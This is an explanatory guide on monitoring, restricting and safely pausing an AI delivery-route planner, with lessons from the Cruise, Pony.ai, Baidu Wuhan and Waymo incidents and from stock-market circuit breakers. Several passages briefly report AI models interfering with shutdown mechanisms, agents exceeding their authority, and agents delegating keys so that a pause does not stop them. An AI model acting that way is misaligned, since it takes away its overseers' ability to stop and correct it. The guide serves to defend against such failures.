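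Each record should carry *version tags* for the planner's release, the map and the checker's rules. If the company tries release 4.3 on 20 vehicles, it can compare their rejection rate with that of the other 180.

The slow monitor also needs *heartbeats*, short messages that each component sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still working. The checker's rejections are too infrequent to serve this purpose, because at 20 a day, about 43% of hours would pass without one even if the checker were working. The number of plans checked is a much better signal. The planner makes about seven plans a minute, so if the checker records none for two minutes, something has almost certainly broken, except perhaps on a very quiet night. A component can also keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing its job. The company can detect this in the checker by sending it a deliberately faulty plan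 every few minutes and confirming that it rejects the plan.

The rule for missing data should also state what to assume until the data return. *AutoAgent0* discards detections more than one second old and does not treat an invalid laser reading as evidence that the road is clear. The delivery company can apply the same principle over longer periods. The times below are illustrative.

| What is missing | What it might mean | What the company assumes meanwhile |
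|---|---|---|
| One vehicle's heartbeat for 30 seconds | A tunnel or a faulty radio | The vehicle has not received any recent change of route |
| Heartbeats from 20 vehicles at once | A network failure or a fault in the slow monitor | The fleet's metrics are unreliable |
| Any plan in the checker's log for two minutes | A fault in the planner, the checker or the link between them | Nobody is testing new plans |
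| A time stamp from the closure feed for five minutes | The feed is down, even if no street has closed | The list of closures is out of date |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other ways monitors fail, including incomplete coverage, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. It recommends deciding in advance what happens when a monitor fails, and keeping safety-critical protection on the machine itself. The delivery company already requires its vehicles to stop at a barrier by themselves if they lose contact.

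### What independence requires

A second copy of the planner would make a poor monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share design faults, which is a particular problem with learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces shared failures.

Giving a checker separate inputs often helps more than improving its code. Suppose the planner proposes 100 routes into closed streets in 30 days. Two involve closures missing from the city's feed, which the planner and checker both read, so the checker misses both. It also misses 1% of the other 98, or about one, which gives the usual three closed-road entries. Cutting the checker's own error rate to a tenth would still leave about two entries. Adding a second source that lists the missing closures, such as reports of barriers from other vehicles, would leave about one.

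The second source must also be hard to corrupt. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on AI control of mobile phone networks, examines whether a monitor can still detect when to switch after an attacker has altered its measurements. Its authors knew of no earlier work on that problem in Simplex designs.

Nesti and colleagues built much of this separation into a small rover. The neural network ran in one isolated part of a single computer, and the monitor and safe controller ran in another, which had no internet access. The two parts exchanged data through a pair of one-way channels. The monitor used laser distance measurements, not the camera. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. The separation was incomplete.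 The network used the same laser data as the monitor, so a faulty laser could give both bad data, and both parts ran on one circuit board, so a power failure would disable them together.

The delivery company's planner account should also not be able to edit the checker's rules, the logs or the thresholds. Someone outside the planner team should own the monitors, because an engineer under pressure to release version 4.3 has a reason to dismiss alerts about it as false.

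The pause needs the same protection. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, some AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. The company can build the pause into the gateway that passes plans to the vehicles. The gateway would accept plans only while it holds a permit, which the monitor renews every minute. The safety manager pauses the planner by stopping the renewals, which the planner cannot restart. A broken monitor also pauses the planner, and the company then loses 40% of its deliveries, so the monitor needs a backup.

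To pause a planner built from several software agents, the gateway has to block all of them and cancel every access key. According to the Stanford commentary, an agent may already have delegated work and handed out keys, so stopping it does not stop the others.

Complete separation can make a system needlessly cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary handovers. This is less risky than letting the planner influence the monitor, but the operator should still test what happens when the information is wrong.

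### Rules, statistics and language models

A monitor can apply fixed rules, look for statistical anomalies or ask a language model to review the planner's work.

| Type of monitor | Coverage | Cost | Weakness it may share with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Faults that someone foresaw, such as a route through a listed closure | Milliseconds per check, plus staff time to keep the rules current | The same outdated map or closure feed |
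| Statistical detector | Unusual inputs or behaviour, including some that nobody foresaw | Little computing, but it needs records of normal operation and someone to investigate false alarms | The same gaps in past data |
| Language model | Problems that depend on meaning, such as a note that a gate closes at 18:00 | Often seconds per check | Similar training, or the same misleading text |

Rules and anomaly detectors complement each other. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated vehicles, uses a function monitor to check that the system meets its requirements, and an anomaly monitor to detect scenes that development and testing did not cover. The requirements may not fit such a scene, so a vehicle can meet all of them and still be in danger.

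*AutoAgent0* compares monitoring methods on 160 routes. The driving system SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8% of them alone, 55.6% with a rule that requested braking at unsafe distances, 46.3% with a statistical monitor of the system's uncertainty, 48.8% with an anomaly detector that called on a language model, and 83.8% with *AutoAgent0* itself. Success required finishing the route, which penalises any method that stops the vehicle, and the researchers let the rival methods intervene only when their proposal scored higher than the original path. The results are therefore not evidence that rules or statistics make poor monitors.

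In one failure, the distance rule requested braking for animals crossing the road, but the original path scored higher, so the vehicle continued and hit them. A monitor's command should therefore override the planner's proposed path instead of being scored against it. In another failure, the uncertainty monitor gave fewer than the three warnings in a row it required, and the vehicle hit a pedestrian. Waiting for repeated warnings reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act.

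A language model could review all of the delivery company's plans. At 4.7 seconds each, 10,000 plans a day would take about 13 hours of model time, and a five-second delay hardly matters while a vehicle waits at the depot. The main drawback would be false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of plans, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, five times the checker's normal number of rejections.

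The evidence for relying on such reviews is also thin. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening. The delivery company should therefore let its fixed rules block plans automatically. Until it has measured how many known faults a language model misses, it should use the model only to flag plans for a closer look.

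## Choose between review, restriction, rollback and pause

When a monitor raises an alert, the delivery company must decide how much authority to take away from the planner. Most alerts don't identify the cause, and a pause cuts deliveries by 40% for as long as it lasts. The company therefore needs milder responses that it can apply within the hour, and it needs to know in advance when each one is too mild.

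### The range of responses

The responses below run from the mildest to the strongest.

| Response | What it protects against | Cost to the delivery company | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Having no evidence of the cause | Storage and some engineering time | The planner is already doing harm |
| Review | A fault that nobody has explained | Half a day's work | The harm comes faster than the answer |
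| Human approval of each plan | Bad plans that a person can recognise | Five minutes of a dispatcher's time per plan | There are too many plans, or the dispatchers stop reading them |
| Smaller domain or volume | Faults in a known place, or the total amount of harm | Some of the deliveries taken from the planner | The fault lies outside the restricted part |
| Return to an earlier version (rollback) | Faults that the new release introduced | The new release's improvements | The cause is the map, the closure feed or the streets |
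| Running the planner without acting on its output (shadow mode) | Every bad plan, while evidence accumulates | 40% of deliveries | The planner can still act through one of its tools |
| Full pause | Anything the planner might do | 40% of deliveries, and no new evidence | The fallback or the handover is itself unsafe |

The company doesn't have to try these options in this order. If rejections triple an hour after release 4.3 goes live, it should roll back to release 4.2 before studying the logs.

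The dispatchers could approve only about one plan in seven, even if they did nothing else. They could review the plans from a single district, at 500 a day or about 21 an hour, or one dangerous type of plan. In the hospital system that Wu and colleagues propose, high-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Wu and colleagues also warn that review depends on the reviewer's attention and that people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily.

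If the company knows where a fault is, narrowing the planner's domain works much better than reducing its volume. If a fault makes closed-road entries ten times as common, at one a day, halving the planner's volume across the city reduces them to one every two days, which is still five times the normal rate. It also loses 20% of deliveries, because the fixed routes complete only 60% of the deliveries they take over. If the fault affects only one district with 500 plans a day, keeping the planner out of that district prevents all the extra entries and loses 2% of deliveries.

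A rollback would not have fixed the outdated map, because release 4.1 would have read the same map and sent vehicles the wrong way down the same streets. A rollback also restores only the software. If an agent has deleted a database, recovering the data requires a backup. For this reason, Wu and colleagues attach an undo plan to each action their system approves. A company that rolls back from release 4.3 to 4.2 may also be running a planner with no valid safety case, because the case for 4.2 expired when 4.3 was released. The company should keep the previous safety case up to date for as long as it might need the previous release.

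Shadow mode reduces deliveries as much as a full pause does, since the vehicles follow the fixed routes in both, but it also gives the company a record of what the planner would have done. Unless someone disconnects the planner's tool for booking charging points, it will reserve chargers for trips that no vehicle is making, and the vehicles on the fixed routes will find those chargers unavailable. If the company suspects that an intruder has tampered with the planner, it should switch the planner off completely.

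The right response depends on the kind of failure as well as its size. Pan and colleagues list rollback and escalation among the controls for an agent that picks the wrong tool or retries endlessly. They list kill switches for an agent that exceeds its authority, and circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs) for groups of agents that amplify one another's errors. This distinction makes sense because an agent that ignores its limits may also ignore tighter ones unless something outside the agent enforces them.

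### California's graded powers

For years, the strongest responses were the only ones available to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV): it could suspend or revoke a driverless car company's permit. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* normally required 30 days' written notice, but it let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if the cars posed an unreasonable risk. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV has acted against only two companies since it began issuing permits.

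One was Pony.ai, which had a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of a rounding error shutting down its driving system. The company corrected the code at once, the recall covered three vehicles, and the federal safety regulator accepted the repair. Even so, Pony.ai did not get its permit back until late 2022, and then had to keep a safety driver in the car. If the DMV had been able to require a safety driver instead of taking away the permit, the company might have kept testing.

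The other was Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, days after another state agency let Cruise expand its commercial service to all hours, its cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked for a cut because it did not want to take the whole fleet off the road and had no power to order anything less. Cruise agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet, with no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The cut was to last until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken corrective action, Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision* reported. The DMV could still suspend Cruise, which was presumably why the company agreed.

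The rules of 28 April 2026 turned this ad hoc agreement into a formal power. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's rules for commercial service, allows the department to reduce the number of vehicles a company runs each day in a given area, the company's operating hours, or its operational design domain, for example by excluding a road type or bad weather. The department can also require a test driver or support worker in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem.

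The best argument for graded powers is that a regulator will use them. If the only choice is to shut a company down or do nothing, officials will often do nothing, and a record of two actions in more than a decade of testing fits that pattern. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) gives the similar reason that some incidents don't require a full suspension. A regulator can also impose a restriction earlier than a suspension, when the evidence is weaker, and the cars still on the road keep producing evidence.

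Critics can reply that a restriction lets everyone feel they have acted while the danger continues. Cruise's fleet cut reduced the number of cars that could block a fire engine but did not change how any of them drove. Six weeks later, a Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian. A full suspension in August would have kept that car off the road, but the California DMV did not suspend the company's driverless permits until 24 October 2023, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). San Francisco had wanted firmer action from the start. The city had asked the state to set safety requirements before allowing driverless services to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

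The Cruise case supports this objection less than it seems to, because the department already had the power to stop Cruise in August 2023 and chose not to use it. The lack of formal restrictions did not make the department firmer. The case does show that a restriction needs an end. California's text sets no date or measurement at which a restriction must become a suspension, and the delivery company should write both into its own rules. For example, if the planner has been restricted for two days and rejections are still above 34 a day, it pauses.

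The 2026 procedure can also be slow. The department must normally give 30 days' notice of a restriction. If the company requests a hearing within ten days and the department has not ruled by the end of the notice period, the restriction doesn't take effect until the department rules. The department can restrict a permit immediately on some grounds, including an "imminent hazard", misrepresented safety information and an open federal recall. An immediate restriction stays in force during the hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. A state needs such safeguards when it limits someone's business, but the delivery company can restrict its own planner without notice or a hearing. If the planner sends one vehicle a day into a closed road, waiting 30 days would allow 30 more entries.

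### Compare the costs

For ordinary faults, the delivery company can choose a response by comparing expected costs. Suppose a faulty planner left running does $150,000 of harm before anyone corrects it. A pause costs $40,000 and prevents all the harm. A restriction costs $10,000 and prevents half. If *p* is the chance that the planner is faulty, the expected costs are:

leave it running = 150,000*p*

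restrict it = 10,000 + 75,000*p*

pause it = 40,000

Given an alert, the chance of a fault was 18% in a quiet month and 70% in the week after a new release.

| Response | Expected cost at 18% | Expected cost at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | $27,000 | $105,000 |
| Restrict it | $23,500 | $62,500 |
| Pause it | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Restriction is cheapest between about 13% and 40%, which includes the 18% case. Below that range, the company does best to leave the planner running while someone reviews it. Above that range, as in the 70% case, it should pause the planner.

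At 18% the margin is thin, so the estimates behind the calculation deserve as much attention as the result. A restriction is better than leaving the planner running only if it prevents at least 37% of the harm. If the engineer restricts the wrong district, the company pays $10,000 for no benefit. If a fault would cost more than about $333,000, a pause becomes the cheapest response even at 18%.

The same calculation gives the value of a quick review. If an engineer could determine with certainty whether the planner was faulty before it did any harm, the company would pause it only when necessary, at an expected cost of 18% of $40,000, or $7,200. That is $16,300 less than restricting the planner without a review. Real reviews are slower and less certain, but the potential saving is a reason to combine a review with a restriction, which limits the harm while the engineer looks for the cause.

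The company should not use this calculation to decide cases that involve irreversible harm. At a 5% chance of a fault, the calculation favors leaving the planner running, because the expected harm of $7,500 is less than the $10,000 cost of a restriction. That is reasonable if the harm consists of late parcels and dented vehicles. But if the fault might send a vehicle into a trench where a crew is working, the company would be risking their lives to save $10,000. Governments do put a price on small risks to life when they plan roads, so the idea is not absurd. But here the company would both choose the price and save the money, and the road crew would have no say.

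Unlawful harm is a simpler case. If the planner is sending vehicles outside the area their permit covers, continuing is illegal even if the expected fine is low.

The company should therefore list the conditions that always stop the planner, or the affected part of its work, and use the sum only for other conditions. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their hospital system. Its thresholds are adjustable and are stricter for irreversible actions, such as a change of medication. Staff cannot adjust two rules: every action must pass the checks, and unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.

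### Decide which responses are automatic

An automatic response makes sense when harm would happen before a person could act and a false alarm would cause little disruption. Rejecting a single plan meets both conditions, because the planner can make another one in seconds. A city-wide pause doesn't meet the second condition, and it doesn't meet the first when a person could act in time.

When rejections reach the threshold of 30 in an hour, the shift supervisor has 15 minutes to decide. The planner makes about 104 more plans in that time, but the company can wait because the checker is still blocking the bad ones it recognises. If the checker fails during the same burst, seven or eight bad plans will reach vehicles before the 15 minutes are up. The gateway should therefore hold all new plans as soon as the checker stops, without waiting for approval. An operator whose planner can do damage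 as fast as Knight Capital's faulty software did needs automatic limits on the planner's actions in total as well as on each one.

The planner also needs a default for when the supervisor doesn't respond. If nobody has answered after 15 minutes, it could automatically drop to half its volume, which is less disruptive than a needless pause and safer than carrying on unchanged.

An AI agent's authority can be easier to reduce than to restore. In Wu and colleagues' design, the hospital's agent earns its freedom separately for each type of task. A circuit breaker reduces that freedom automatically when results get worse, but loosening a threshold needs a board's approval. Loosening one by mistake could harm a patient, while a mistaken reduction takes up some staff time.

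A person can also make the decision and leave the execution to software. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to accept electronic messages from emergency officials that close an area to their cars. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A fire officer at the scene has information that no monitor collects, but can't contact every car individually. The company can meet the deadline only if it has built and tested the restriction beforehand. At the delivery company, the planner makes about 14 plans in two minutes, so the gateway has to reject any new route through the area while the planner reroutes the vehicles inside it.

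Outsiders can deliberately trigger any automatic stop. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless cars in California by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the State Assembly's paper. If three reports of barriers from the public were enough to close a district to the delivery planner, one person could close it by sending false reports from three phones. The company can still respond automatically to such reports by imposing a small restriction that expires unless a dispatcher confirms it.

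### When triggers are too close together

Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give people time to think. Research on these halts raises the possibility that a trigger can speed up the rush to sell it is meant to stop.

China introduced a market-wide rule for halting stock trading on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the timings in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January the index reached the 5% limit at 13:12 and the 7% limit at 13:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58, so the market was open for only about a minute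 between the two halts. The regulators suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market lost more than 10% of its value.

Many people blamed the *magnet effect*. Traders who expect a halt sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, and their sales push the price towards the trigger. The two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart. In the United States the limits are 7%, 13% and 20%, according to Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, so after a first halt the index must fall another six points to trigger the second.

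The research on the effect is divided. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices become more volatile as the market nears the trigger, making a halt more likely, and found support for it in market data. Jian and colleagues found a narrower effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not increase near the trigger, but sudden price jumps became more likely. They found no such link in a comparison period without the rule. Demand for immediate trades also rose before a halt, while the supply of offers to trade did not.

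Other studies found no magnet effect. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found none between China's two limits, which critics had said were too close together. *Circuit breakers and market quality* reports that traders held back just before the four US trading halts of March 2020 instead of rushing to sell. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed the American rules, concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

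China's experience is therefore weaker evidence than the timings suggest. The rule stopped trading on only two days, in a market that had fallen 45% the previous summer. The narrow gap probably did make the second halt come sooner, but that could be because a nervous market can easily fall two more points, with or without a magnet effect. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

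Triggers can also affect one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese shares with separate daily limits on price rises. On one measure, the pull of those limits on prices grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide circuit breaker's trigger.

Unlike the delivery planner, the people around it may fear a pause, as traders do. A shift manager who sees 28 rejections in an hour might rush out the urgent parcels before the count reaches 30, and the extra plans would bring more rejections.

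A more likely problem is that one response triggers another. Suppose vehicles are sending the dispatchers 45 requests for help an hour when the company starts requiring a person to approve every plan in one district. The approvals add 21 an hour, and the total of 66 exceeds the limit of 60 in claim 6 of the safety case. The resulting alert would be correct, because the dispatchers are overloaded, but the planner has not become worse. The company should check the dispatchers' workload before it adds approvals, and count approvals separately from requests for help.

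*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting a market when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level, which in its model weakens the magnet effect. An easier remedy for the delivery company is to leave more room between its thresholds. If 30 rejections an hour trigger a restriction and 35 trigger a pause, a planner that averages 30 will reach 35 by chance in about one hour in five. With the pause at 60, chance alone would almost never trigger it, and the restriction would have time to work.

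## Make the pause itself safe

A pause is also a command, so the delivery company should put it through the same hazard analysis as a route. It can cause harm if it comes at the wrong moment or if nothing is ready to take over. Engineers easily overlook this risk because they add the pause as a protection.

A protection of this kind caused Pony.ai's crash in Fremont, California, in October 2021. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a diagnostic check in the car's planning system was meant to detect errors in its location data. During a test run, the check wrongly flagged a harmless rounding error as a location error and shut down the driving system while the car was moving. The car's momentum carried it into a street sign within two and a half seconds, but no one was injured.

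A faulty health check triggered the shutdown while the planner was working, and the shutdown took control of a moving car away from the software without giving it to anything else. A delivery vehicle at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in two and a half seconds. Pony.ai's correction dealt with rounding errors, but a false alarm from another check would be just as dangerous if a shutdown still left the car without a driver. Every monitor raises some false alarms, so the delivery company should design its pause for a planner that may be healthy and vehicles that are partway through a task.

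### When a stopped system is safe

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can stop when something breaks, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working. A conveyor belt is usually fail-safe. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, and so does a nuclear reactor's cooling system, because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a hospital pauses an AI agent that coordinates care, patients still need their medication on time, so staff must take over at once.

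Many systems fall between the two. A delivery vehicle is safe when stopped in a parking space but not on a railway crossing. The length of the pause matters too, since a parked vehicle full of frozen food is fine for an hour but not for a day.

The driving industry calls a safe state a "minimal risk condition", a term that can hide these differences. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard behind the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level possible. A car that stops in a live traffic lane might meet this definition, but the delivery company needs a stricter one.

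Because separate software drives the company's vehicles, the company can instantly take all decisions away from the planner without stopping any of them. The gateway rejects new plans, and each vehicle keeps driving on the last route the checker approved. The company then has some time to bring the vehicles to rest or move them to the fixed routes.

### Choose a safe state for each situation

The company's first design step is to list the situations a vehicle could be in when the pause begins and choose a safe state for each.

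| Situation | Safe state | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| At the depot | Stay there | Blocking the gate for returning vehicles |
| On an open street, with everything working | Finish the route if the checker still accepts it, or park legally | Stopping in the lane |
| In a tunnel or on a railway crossing | Drive clear of it, then park | Stopping at once |
| Just after a collision | Stay still until a person confirms that nobody is under or near the vehicle | Pulling over |
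| With a fault in the brakes or driving software | Come to a controlled stop and wait for a recovery crew | Driving on to find a better place |
| Out of contact with the company | Drive to the nearest parking place on a stored list | Waiting in the lane for instructions |

A vehicle also has to recognise which situation it is in, and Cruise's car failed to do so in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Koopman, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet if a wheel hadn't slipped against her body and triggered a fault response. She survived with severe injuries.

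Cruise had defined more than one safe state. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that its software either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this crash as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

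Better classification helps, but a collision is also when a car's sensors are least reliable. Part of the pedestrian's body was too close to the Cruise car for its laser sensors to detect. A safer design keeps the vehicle where it is by default after any collision until a person has checked the situation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

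The pull-over had a purpose, since a stationary car blocks traffic and other drivers may run into it. San Francisco had complained for months about stranded robotaxis, and Koopman suspects that the complaints influenced the design. An operator that counts only blocked lanes will tend to build vehicles that move when they should wait, so the delivery company should also count how often a vehicle moves without a person's approval after a collision.

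### What Cruise disclosed

Cruise lost its permits over the car's second movement, partly because of a dispute about what the company had told regulators. When Cruise met several agencies on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it a video ending at the first stop, without mentioning any further movement, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees maintained that they had played the full video.

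The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the dispute for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. The firm concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably stopped officials at three of the meetings from seeing it properly. The firm could not determine which video the department had seen. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging in those meetings because they planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. At a separate meeting with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, the video played properly and Cruise discussed the dragging.

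The investigators worked for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, so their view of the company's intentions deserves some caution. According to Fortune (2024), they called Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive" and "nontransparent". This criticism is more convincing because it went against their client.

According to the California State Assembly, Cruise never got its driverless permits back after the October suspension, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service. Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging arguably forced the shutdown more than the crash did.

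The car automatically sent the remote staff a three-second video and then a 14-second one. Both showed the collision but not the pull-over, which was part of the problem. The delivery company should keep recording until a vehicle has come to its final stop, because harm can occur while it is stopping.

### Finish or undo work in progress

When the company pauses the planner, 200 vehicles may be carrying parcels loaded for routes the planner chose. The fixed routes won't pass all those addresses. The simplest solution is to let each vehicle finish its current deliveries, as long as the checker retests the rest of its route whenever the list of closures changes. If the checker rejects the route, or the company no longer trusts the checker, the vehicle parks.

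The planner also makes changes in other systems, such as booking charging points. When the company pauses the planner, it has to cancel bookings for trips that will no longer take place and tell customers whose deliveries will be late.

The main danger in pausing a software agent is unfinished work. Suppose the company also uses a language-model agent to rebook missed deliveries. The agent cancels each old slot, charges the customer $5 and then books a new slot. If it is paused right after the charge, the customer has paid for a delivery that hasn't been booked. The agent may also have locked the customer's record, so that a person can't correct the mistake.

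An orderly pause for such an agent has five steps:

1. Refuse new tasks.
2. List every task that is running, waiting or scheduled, including those the agent has passed to other agents.
3. Give each running task a short time, perhaps two minutes, to finish or reach a point where it can safely stop.
4. Undo the tasks that are still incomplete, starting with the most recent action in each.
5. Cancel the agent's access keys, release its locks and confirm that nothing is still running.

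The company should cancel the keys first if it suspects that the agent is misbehaving or that an intruder controls it, because an untrustworthy agent could use the two minutes to do more damage. A separate program with its own access then has to clean up, so an undo plan that only the agent can carry out is useless when the company needs it most. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the agent should leave them until the rest of the task has succeeded.

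The agent may have sent the $5 charge and stopped before the bank replied, so nobody knows whether the charge went through. If the fallback sends it again, the customer may pay twice. The usual solution is to give each charge a unique number and have the bank ignore any number it has already processed. Staff or software can then safely repeat the request.

A pause also has to stop delegated sub-tasks, such as a second agent messaging 300 customers overnight. The company can give every sub-task a one-minute permit, like the one its gateway needs to accept plans. Each sub-task checks its permit before every action and stops if nobody has renewed it. The company must also look for jobs the agent scheduled for later, because they may not show up on a list of running programs.

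### Start a fallback that can work alone

The fixed routes can't carry every delivery, so the company must decide in advance which deliveries will wait. If it puts medicines and fresh food first, the shift supervisor won't have to argue with customers during an emergency.

It should also keep the fallback ready by having the checker retest the fixed routes whenever the closures change, even on days when nobody expects to use them. During the changeover, the gateway must accept plans for each vehicle from only one source, either the planner or the fallback, so that no vehicle receives conflicting routes.

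A fallback doesn't help if it depends on the part that has just failed. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, may have had this problem in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when many of its cars stopped on main roads and elevated highways. Zhang reported for the news service ECNS that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. A Reuters report in The Standard cited a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars and local media reports that some passengers were inside for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries.

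The official explanation was only a preliminary finding of "system failure". Weeks later, Baidu had still not commented on the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

Press reports go further. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which reportedly triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that made each car stop where it was. The article also reports several rear-end collisions and emergency buttons that brought no effective help. A later report on the same site, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), blames a fault in the cloud system itself and quotes a passenger who needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Neither article cites an official finding on the cause.

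If press reports are accurate, each car did roughly what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable when one car loses its connection, but a failure in a shared cloud service can stop a hundred cars at once, and the people who would normally help may lose contact with them at the same time.

The delivery company's vehicles can avoid this by storing a map and a list of legal parking places. A vehicle that loses contact would follow its route to the nearest legal place and park. The company should limit how long a vehicle may drive without contact, perhaps to five minutes, because the vehicle's list of closures is going out of date.

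China's regulators have moved in the same direction. After the Wuhan outage they stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, but they had allowed them again by late July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. In June they completed a draft national safety standard. According to 凤凰网, it required a driving system to choose and carry out a reasonable response locally when its connection is unstable or remote help fails, and not to leave the problem to remote staff.

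China issued the standard in final form on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721-2026, and it becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, and Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that it sets requirements for starting and carrying out minimum-risk strategies. Neither report mentions the draft's rule on lost connections, so a manufacturer should check the final wording before relying on that rule.

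### Stagger the stop

Even vehicles that handle a problem well can overwhelm the people who support them. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked streets while they waited.

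Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't judge how far its staff fell behind.

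Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may also manage their queues badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. In San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others, so answering requests in order of arrival could mean helping a car that can't move until someone frees the one in front.

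The delivery company has the same weakness, because its five dispatchers can answer only 60 requests an hour. Suppose that in a blackout each of the 200 vehicles crosses ten dark traffic signals an hour, handling 95% of the crossings alone and asking for help with the rest. The dispatchers then receive 100 requests an hour, and the queue grows by 40 an hour.

A badly designed pause is worse, because every vehicle may ask at once:

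200 requests / 60 an hour = 3.33 hours, or 3 hours 20 minutes

Each request takes five minutes, so the dispatchers answer five immediately, five more after five minutes, and so on. The average vehicle waits more than an hour and a half for an answer. If new requests also arrive at 30 an hour, they take up half the dispatchers' time and the backlog lasts 6 hours 40 minutes.

The company can stagger the stop, teach the vehicles to park by themselves, or both. The table assumes that one vehicle in ten still needs help parking.

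| How the vehicles stop | Requests | Longest wait for a dispatcher | Last request finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stop and ask at once | 200 together | 3 h 15 min | 3 h 20 min |
| 15 stop and ask every 15 minutes | 15 at a time | 10 min | 3 h 20 min |
| All park by themselves | 20 together | 15 min | 20 min |
| 50 park by themselves every 10 minutes | 5 at a time | None | 35 min |

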